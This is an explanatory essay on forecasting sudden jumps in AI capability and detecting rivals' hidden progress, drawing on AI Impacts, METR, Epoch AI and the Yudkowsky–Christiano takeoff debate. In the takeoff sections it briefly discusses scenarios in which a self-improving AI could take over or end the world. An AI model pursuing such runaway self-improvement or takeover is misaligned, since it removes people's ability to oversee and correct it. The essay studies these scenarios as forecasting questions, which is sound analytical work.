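# Forecasting sudden jumps in AI capability and detecting concealed progress by rivals

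## What a sudden jump is and what concealed progress is

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence extend a trend. A forecaster plots how well successive AI systems have done on a set of tests, draws a line through the points and extends it a few years. This method can fail in two ways. Capability may rise well above the line, which is a capability jump (many writers call it a discontinuity). The plot may also be missing the most advanced work because a state or company has got further than it admits, which is concealed progress. Concealed progress matters most when it belongs to a rival, meaning any other developer, public or private, whose progress the observer has reason to care about.

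Sudden jumps and concealed progress both affect who gets warning of what. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI may develop. Its paper *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* links jumps to one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a single deployment that changes a great deal, and other surprises. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work.) Concealment can produce the same surprises, but it can also produce the opposite mistake, in which a government wrongly believes a rival is ahead and starts racing to catch up.

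### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a jump as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above what the earlier trend predicts. Because tests of AI use many different units, it expresses the size of a jump as the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain.

Computer chess provides a small, clear example of a sudden jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and publishes their Elo ratings, which are higher for programs that are more likely to beat others. In 2007 the best program's rating jumped by an amount that AI Impacts estimated at a bit over five years of progress at the previous rate.

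The arithmetic is simple, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets it out:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier gain per year − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new machine now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

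Because of the subtraction at the end, the formula counts only progress above the old trend line. If a measure stays flat for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once, the formula gives a jump of zero.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies, calls jumps of 10 to 100 years of progress "moderate" and longer ones "large", so the chess step is too small to count as either. Those thresholds suit records that run for decades or centuries. In AI, a jump of a single year would be notable, because systems a year apart are very different. AI Impacts also excludes first appearances. When a new brand of scooter goes on sale, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one. By the formula, that is infinitely many years of progress, even though the change is unimportant.

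The "earlier gain per year" is the weak part of this measure, because someone has to decide where the old trend began and whether it was a straight line or a curve. AI Impacts says its researchers made these choices by judgment. They call a jump "robust" only if the earlier points followed a clear enough pattern for the new one to stand out, since almost any new point will miss a line drawn through sparse or scattered data.

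### Two yardsticks for AI

AI as a whole has no equivalent of the Swedish chess list, so forecasters rely heavily on two substitutes. The first is the time horizon, which the testing organisation METR introduced in its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

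The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI computes the scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, by estimating the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model at the same time, according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the scale is arbitrary, fixed so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, so only the gaps between models are meaningful.

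The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve used to measure it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic about ten weeks later, one of 719 minutes. If the time horizon grows by a fixed number of minutes each year from zero in 2019, the step between them is a jump of nearly ten years. If it doubles every seven months, the long-run rate in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the same step is a jump of between six and seven months. METR found that a doubling curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, so the smaller figure is more credible. The jump would be smaller still if the doubling had already sped up, a possibility raised in the same paper.

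The essay's deeper complaint is that nobody has shown that a doubling of the time horizon, or a gain of ten ECI points, represents the same amount of capability at the bottom of the scale as at the top, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer. Better curve-fitting won't fix this. Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims something close to this equivalence for the ECI, "in theory", but grants that other things people care about may not rise in step with it. The dispute hardly matters for ranking models, but it matters a great deal for measuring jumps, which requires comparing the sizes of advances.

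### Steps, trend breaks and apparent jumps

A jump is a single step up, after which progress may well continue at the old pace. A trend break is a lasting change in the pace, with or without a jump. Both happened at once in aviation. AI Impacts found that the Fairey Delta 2, a jet that set the airspeed record in 1956, was 19 years ahead of the trend, and that the record then began rising by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16.

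AI progress plausibly had a trend break in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering). The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, while Epoch AI estimates a rate of 6 points a year for models without that feature. Over two years, the difference adds up to 16 points, about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

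At the time, an observer can't easily tell a one-off jump from the start of a faster trend. One high point looks the same whether later points continue from it at the old slope or a steeper one. AI Impacts' rule of thumb is to start a new trend at the third point, after two surprises in a row. Even then, the new pace may not last. Grace (2020), looking at the tallest structures in history, treats the Egyptian pyramid of Djoser more as the start of faster growth than as a one-off jump. That growth ended with the tallest pyramid, and nobody built anything higher for nearly four thousand years.

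An apparent jump is one that outsiders see because of the measure they use or because a developer disclosed something late, rather than because the technology itself jumped. The chess step is partly of this kind. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* re-examined the Swedish ratings, dated the step to 2008, and put its size at four years of progress. It also noted that the Swedish testers had moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists, whose testers hadn't changed their machines, also recorded a huge jump around that time, so the new software was a real advance. But the Swedish jump exceeded the others by roughly the 120 points that the average program on the Swedish list gained, and that excess came from the faster hardware.

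AI's apparent acceleration in 2024 may partly reflect a change in the tests. According to the essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, many new benchmarks appeared around then that focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are good at these tasks, and the newer tests also separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the older ones did. METR's task set has a similar change, from very short tasks to longer ones. Epoch AI's index and METR's measure could therefore both start rising faster at about the same time even if AI sped up less than they suggest, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI, by contrast, treats a change in its index's slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the method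 as a way to detect rapid accelerations. The essay calls its own explanation "far from conclusive", and it is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the break but a weaker reason to doubt that one occurred.

### When hidden progress comes to light

Late disclosure is the other source of apparent jumps, and it is where forecasting overlaps with detection. Public measurements follow releases. METR, for example, publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, sometimes well after starting the measurement, and warns readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable models. Any model a developer holds back is missing from the public trend until it is released.

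Take a rival that stood level with the best public models two years ago. Since then the public frontier has climbed by 14 ECI points a year, and the rival, working in private, has climbed by 21. Now it publishes. Its model lands 14 points above the public line, a one-year jump by the formula above. Yet the rival never made a jump. It had a trend break, two years old, that nobody outside could see. (Had it merely kept pace in silence, it would have landed on the line, and the formula would give zero, however startled the people who had taken its silence for failure.)

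That 14-point gap could come from a recent breakthrough or from a long period of concealed progress. The chart would look the same either way, so an outsider needs evidence other than the test scores to tell which happened. If the rival had a breakthrough last month, its lead is a month old and others may soon find the same idea. If it has been pulling away for two years, it has had better systems than outsiders knew for most of that time, work on its next model may be well advanced, and the people responsible for monitoring it missed its progress. Observers argued over a similar question in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

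### What can be hidden, and by whom

Concealed progress covers several things that leave different traces. Chips are the bulkiest, since a large AI project needs tens of thousands of them or more, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Analysts count this hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates this from each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e.

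Measuring in H100 equivalents (H100e) matters because a plain count of chips can mislead. Epoch AI estimates that the number of Google's chips shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power in those shipments doubled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e at the start of 2026, so a secret site of 100,000 H100e would have held less than 1% of it. Declared computing power is also hard to measure, because developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have. Epoch AI often has to infer the figure from power capacity and spending.

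A training run, the long computation that produces a model, is harder to see than the chips it uses. An observer may know all about a data centre without knowing what is running in it. A research idea is harder still to see, since it may exist only in a few people's heads and notes. A finished model is a set of files, and outsiders may learn of it only when its developer sells it, publishes results from it or visibly uses it. A rival can be open about one of these and secretive about the rest, so evidence that it has declared all its chips does little to show whether it has an unreleased model.

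States and companies also hide progress for different reasons and for different lengths of time. A company eventually has to earn money from its work, which usually means showing it to customers, so corporate secrecy tends to delay disclosure more than prevent it. A state can classify a project and never sell the result. This distinction is less clear when a government directs or funds a company's research. Progress can also be concealed without deceit, as when a firm keeps its methods private for ordinary commercial reasons and so makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how far along it is.

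### Revising an estimate

Evidence about hidden work is nearly always indirect, and a single observation seldom settles anything. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which an observation should shift an estimate. In its odds form it reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 3 mean a probability of 25%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

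An analyst wants to know whether the rival's 14-point lead came from a long secret effort or a recent breakthrough. She starts from a base rate, meaning how often comparable surprises in the past came from long secret efforts, and puts the odds of a secret effort at 1 to 3, or 25%. She then learns that the rival placed an unusually large order for chips two years ago. She estimates that 60% of developers with a long secret effort would have placed such an order, compared with 20% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3, so the new odds are 3 to 3, an even chance. Analysts call the order an indicator, meaning a sign that is more likely if a hidden project exists than if it doesn't. If she had thought both kinds of developer equally likely to place the order, the ratio would have been 1 and she would have had no reason to change her estimate.

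## Theories of when AI progress would jump

Any estimate of how likely a jump is needs a starting point, and in AI much of the argument over that starting point has been theoretical. In 2008, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Robin Hanson held that AI would change the world gradually, as farming and industry had. His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In September 2021 Yudkowsky had the argument again with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, over Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. ("Takeoff" is the field's word for the passage from useful AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI.)

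Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to eventually remake the world, but they disagreed about the years just before. Christiano expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, so people would see very large effects well before the largest ones. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a new kind of system ended the world. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker AI from raising output much, since a vaccine already takes only a day to design but far longer to approve.

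### Yudkowsky's case for abrupt gains

Yudkowsky granted that every invention has precursors, but argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. His main example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but build nothing comparable to the nuclear plants people build. Evolution selected humans for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the abilities this produced turned out to work far more widely, including in nuclear physics. Yudkowsky inferred that a small change to a design can sometimes bring many abilities at once, and that AI developers could stumble on such a change.

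He also doubted that competition would make progress gradual. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first atomic pile worked outside the main areas of investment, on ideas that few others were pursuing. If AGI depends on a similarly neglected idea, the first group to find it may have no close competitor.

He based his third argument, about self-improvement, on the physics of that same atomic pile. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons, but grows without limit if it leads to 1.001. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI might come only a month, or an hour, before one that is superb at it.

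### Christiano's case for a worse version first

Christiano argued that competition would make sudden jumps in the world's best AI system rare. If an AI able to take over the world is worth a certain sum to build, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on one that could only transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. With many well-funded competitors, somebody would build it. Individual projects would still make big gains from a single fix, but the builders of the best system would usually have made the easy improvements already. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any system could improve itself enormously in a day, another would be able to do so in a month, and it would make those improvements first.

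Christiano replied to the argument from evolution that traits nobody is optimising often change abruptly, and that evolution was not optimising for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. Yudkowsky answered that this is a reason AI might go differently, but that a small change did once produce a very large gain in ability. AI Impacts sides with Christiano and adds that people may owe their success less to better individual brains than to language and the sharing of inventions. The evolutionary case shows that such a leap can happen, but it is poor evidence of how often one would. It is a single example, and evolution differs from engineering in what it optimises for, the difference that matters most to the argument.

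AI Impacts also considers the idea that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, which somebody could find in a single step. It objects that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. Software being easy to copy doesn't create a jump by itself either. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines at once, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse.

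*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* describes the disagreement as one over whether the big gains come from existing systems moving up their improvement curves or from new systems on much steeper ones. Katja Grace replied that she cares whether one system does much better than the one before it. In her view, a sudden change partway through training matters only if it leads to such an improvement between systems.

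### What each conceded

Christiano conceded that an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day started, because they would be putting years of unused ability to use all at once. He also accepted that a sudden enough rise in spending would bring his expectations closer to Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky accepted that AGI might first be reached through a well-explored approach that many firms were improving in small steps, though he still expected that approach to end in sudden and fatal behaviour. He said his view allowed for AI first raising world economic growth to 10% a year, and that if this clearly happened, it would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. He also admitted that events between 2015 and 2020 had departed further from Hanson's expectations than he himself had predicted.

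Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a near-term bet but didn't settle on one in that exchange. Yudkowsky's confident claims were about what happens once AI passes some threshold, and before that he was as willing as anyone to extrapolate a straight line. If both theories predict smooth progress for now, observing it gives little reason to favour either. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's theory ought to predict more jumps along the way, in ordinary products as well as in the final system. If it didn't, he said, Yudkowsky could not claim past surprises such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as successes for it.

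### Surges of investment

AlphaGo also illustrates how a jump can happen without special insight. Christiano attributed its lead to money and staff, since a large laboratory had entered a field where a single programmer could previously hold the record. He estimated the resulting jump at a few years of progress.

Suppose a field has spent $1 million a year for ten years, and its results improve by one step each time its total spending doubles. At that rate of spending, the next two steps would take 30 years. If a large company instead spends $30 million in one year, it reaches both steps 29 years early, even if its ideas are no better than anyone else's.

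A sudden surge in spending is much harder in a field that already spends heavily. In 2021 Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. A surge also has to exceed the growth already in the trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a company that tripled its chips in a year would stay roughly on trend. The paper also notes that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than on current revenue. Expectations can change faster than sales, which makes a surge (or a collapse) easier than in an industry funded by its earnings.

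AI Impacts questions whether adding hardware alone would cause a jump. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using as much of it as they could. For a jump to happen, the opportunity for such gains would have to appear suddenly, for instance because a new algorithm made far better use of existing chips.

### When AI does the research

AI Impacts finds the self-improvement argument unconvincing because positive feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate anything. It says what would change its mind, including a quantitative model of the loop that pointed to very fast growth. Researchers have since built such models. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research.

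The simplest version has one important number, r, which is how many times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The software level is the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far. A low r means that new ideas are quickly getting harder to find. If AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software level doubles the research done each month.

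One doubling of effort gives r doublings of software, so one doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of effort. Cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time, and every doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But the AI now supplies effort twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives:

time for this doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

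At r = 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times the effort of the last and takes 79% of the time. At r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times the effort and takes 135% of the time. If the first doubling takes six months, the difference soon becomes very large:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | about 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
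| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | about 7 years | 27 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, is exponential when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1. If r stays at 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 29 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. In reality, some resource would run short first and r would fall.

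Christiano suggested in passing that AI might double the speed of AI research, double it again six months later, and double it again three months after that. In this model, the time between doublings can keep halving only if each doubling takes no more effort than the last, so his example accelerates faster than any finite value of r allows.

Even at r = 1.5, each doubling is only somewhat quicker than the one before, which is why AI Impacts says such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look much like one from outside. How closely it resembles one depends on how often outsiders see the progress. If a company's software follows the first row of the table and the company releases a model every six months, the software level doubles once in the six months before the first release, about 1.3 times in the next six months, 1.9 times in the third period and 3.4 times in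 the fourth. Measured against the original pace of two doublings a year, the fourth release is a jump of about 1.2 years, even though progress inside the company was smooth throughout.

In this model, software progress also compounds far more slowly than the reaction in an atomic pile. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second, so a tiny excess over 1 compounds almost at once, whereas software doublings take months. Starting again from a six-month doubling, ten doublings take about 71 months at r = 0.95 and 52 months at r = 1.05. If r drifted slowly past 1, nobody would notice on the day it happened. An abrupt change would require either a sudden jump in r, perhaps from the kind of insight Yudkowsky has in mind, or a large speed-up from the handover from human to AI researchers.

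That second possibility is separate from r. Suppose software and computing power have each supplied half of recent progress, and computing power then stops growing. Software would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of normal progress in one year. With r at 1, the handover of research to AI would have to provide that sixfold speed-up alone. The pace rises gradually if AI takes over research one task at a time, but it could rise all at once if one missing skill is holding everything back.

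### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI does all the research and ask what the loop looks like now. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. It requires

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

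where algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model of given ability. The return to research is the counterpart of r. They set it at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use Epoch AI's data, in which one extra ECI point goes with a gain of roughly 15% in efficiency or training compute. With a return of 1, a 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if a model one point better makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, which means Anthropic would have met the condition if changing from one to the other had raised its research productivity by that much.

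Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive in the spring of 2026. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a gain of about ninefold.

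The fourfold figure is probably too high, even according to its source. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Speeding up engineers also raises research output by less than it raises their own output, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour.

Other uncertainties work in the opposite direction. An average over 16 points would not show a recent rise in the return, and the authors think it has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return over those points would have been 19%, above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. One estimate the authors cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%, below the 9% average return they estimate. Faster growth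 in research inputs would raise the threshold again. Their conclusion that AI has not reached a self-sustaining acceleration is reasonable on the figures they chose, but changing a single input can reverse it. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Measuring AI's contribution to research

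Outsiders know least about the middle term, the extra research that comes from a better model. Most published figures measure something related. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep climb from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has also said that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Companies don't spend this much on tools they think useless, but these figures measure how heavily researchers use AI, not how much sooner their projects finish.

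Lines of code are a weak measure of research progress because they are easy to multiply without doing more research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that each engineer at the company merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that meant eight times the research, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would be close to sustaining itself. A comparison of research decisions from the same source is more informative. Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

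A more direct test is to give agents a research problem and see what they achieve. The Decoder describes one that METR based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Eighty-two improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that a further 1% improvement would take a person about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Six AI models then tried to improve on the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend, and AI agents have so far made only small contributions. The test is hard because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low apples first. If the comparison is right, the first months of using agents would bring a burst of gains, which would be a poor guide to how fast the rest will come.

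### Why an acceleration might stop

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further savings depend almost entirely on the other process. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already runs at 50% of a chip's possible speed can at most double in speed. The Next Web reports a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

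Computing power could be a harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms do nothing until a developer has enough chips to use them, and automated research would stall until more hardware was available. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow. If chips had been scarce, they might have looked for different ones, and automated researchers could do the same. The historical data can't separate these explanations.

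A real acceleration could also be narrow. Automated research works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in coding, mathematics and making programs run faster. Those skills help with AI research, so they could speed up together while skills that are harder to check improved at the old rate. A forecaster would then see a trend break in coding and mathematics tests but might see very little change in AI's effect on the wider economy.

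## How often past technologies jumped

There are theoretical reasons why AI capability might jump, but they don't provide a starting probability. AI Impacts tried to estimate one by counting jumps in the history of technology, from building heights to book prices. Only two of its trends came from AI, chess ratings and the error rates of image-labeling programs, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress.

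### How AI Impacts chose and measured its trends

According to AI Impacts, the researchers began by posting questions on Facebook and Quora, offering payment for good examples and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They collected about ninety suggestions but never started or never finished investigating around fifty of them.

For each technology, the researchers looked for something to measure. A cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, what the cleaning costs, or how many workers get hurt. The researchers favoured measures that seemed likely to show a jump and had usable data. They avoided measures that jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

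They then went through each trend point by point, assuming a straight line or steady percentage growth unless the data very clearly followed another curve. They calculated the growth rate using only the first and last points of the stretch they judged relevant.

As with METR's time horizon, the choice of curve can greatly change the answer. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of steady percentage growth. But the researchers had no full record of the world's largest ships, so they used Royal Navy warships as a stand-in. Those warships had grown along an ever-steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

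Finally, a researcher judged whether each jump was robust. The vaguer the trend, the larger the jump had to be. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the record height had risen from 5 to 13 metres in seven thousand years. Those data are sparse, but at 62.5 metres the pyramid was far above any plausible trend. The next record-holder, the pyramid at Meidum, was also more than 1,000 years early by the formula, but its jump was not judged robust because the trend after Djoser was unclear.

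### What the investigation found

Ten events caused robust jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress:

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
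| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

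The investigation's main page adds 53 events with "smaller or less robust" jumps. The accompanying post, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), splits these into five robust jumps of 10 to 100 years and 48 departures from trends that were too unclear to make the departures remarkable. Both pages therefore give a total of 63 events. The post opens with 37 trends, but its summary and the main page give 38, and the published percentages are based on 38. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one robust jump of more than a century.

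The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Ocean liners held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber, about four times as fast. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but their speed didn't count towards this record until one could fly roughly 1,600 miles without landing. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the liners.

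Missiles made a similar jump in speed. A missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel at about 7,000 knots or more, so the first one to do it was bound to be much faster than aircraft. Grace points out that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump.

The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons had several causes. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945, built in secret, were around 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and their chain reaction needed a minimum mass of material to work. The project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Grace adds that by the time people understood such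 a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a very large effort, so there was no long period of small attempts.

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Physicists took a 1957 theory to mean that superconductivity was impossible above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and a year later a related ceramic did so at over 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, so this was a trend break as well as a jump.

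Grace counted 15 trends whose pace changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should consider faster progress more likely to follow. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because the first point on a steeper slope lies above the old trend line and can be counted as a jump.

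### From a count to a probability

AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 robust jumps of over a century's progress per trend per year, or 0.1% a year. It calculated a rate for each trend, then averaged them, so that a record covering thousands of years wouldn't outweigh one covering fifty. Among trends with at least one such jump, the average was 0.2% a year.

A forecaster can turn a yearly rate into a probability with a standard formula:

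chance of at least one jump = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

The term e^(−rate × years) is the chance of no jump during the period. At an illustrative rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one jump in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. This is slightly below 10% because some decades would contain more than one jump. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year, the ten-year chance is about 1%.

The formula assumes that the rate never changes and that one jump doesn't make another more likely. It also covers only one trend. Someone watching ten unrelated trends, each with a 0.1% chance of a jump a year, would have a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one jump in a decade. AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so the chance would be lower for someone watching ten of them.

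Counting by years may also be the wrong approach for a field that moves as fast as AI. AI Impacts reports that 1.4% of new data points in a trend were robust jumps of over a century. If an AI measure gained ten new points in a year and each had a 1.4% chance of being a jump, the chance of a jump that year would be 13%. That is surely too high, since records that fall every few weeks usually fall by small amounts. Still, the estimate changes from 0.1% to 13% depending on whether jumps are assumed to come with the passing of time or with each new attempt.

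### Weaknesses in the count

The AI Impacts researchers deliberately looked for jumps, so they found more than a random sample would have contained. AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls its result a "loose upper bound" on how often jumps occur in similar trends. It says it wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and where they arise. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

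AI Impacts also chose what to measure after hearing about the event. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. But a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts measured a message of 140 characters and found a jump equal to two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. It would have found no jump if it had measured a long report.

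Across the whole collection, jumps were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Three trends tracked something close to overall value, including cost, and had no jumps, although Grace warns that these were hard to measure. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

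AI Impacts explains this with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would jump, but buyers would pay so much more that value for money would hardly change. If this holds for AI, forecasters should expect more jumps in scores on individual tests than in value for money.

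Gaps in early records can also make progress look sudden. Cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be jumps of more than a thousand years, but AI Impacts thinks it may be missing the machines that came before them. The robustness test removes many such cases, leaving 20 of the 88 jumps that the 63 events produced (one event can cause jumps in several trends). The test relies on judgment, so another researcher might get different results. Grace expects that further work could change the list of ten by one or two entries and would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

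### A second estimate, from fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the list.

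To compare this with AI Impacts' results, Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 plausible big jumps would prove large and robust on closer study. That gives 4 in 50, which he rounded up to about 10%. A reply from the AI Impacts side reported that AI Impacts had studied seven of the 12 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. Applying that share to all 12 gives about five in 50, close to Sempere's estimate, though seven cases is a small sample.

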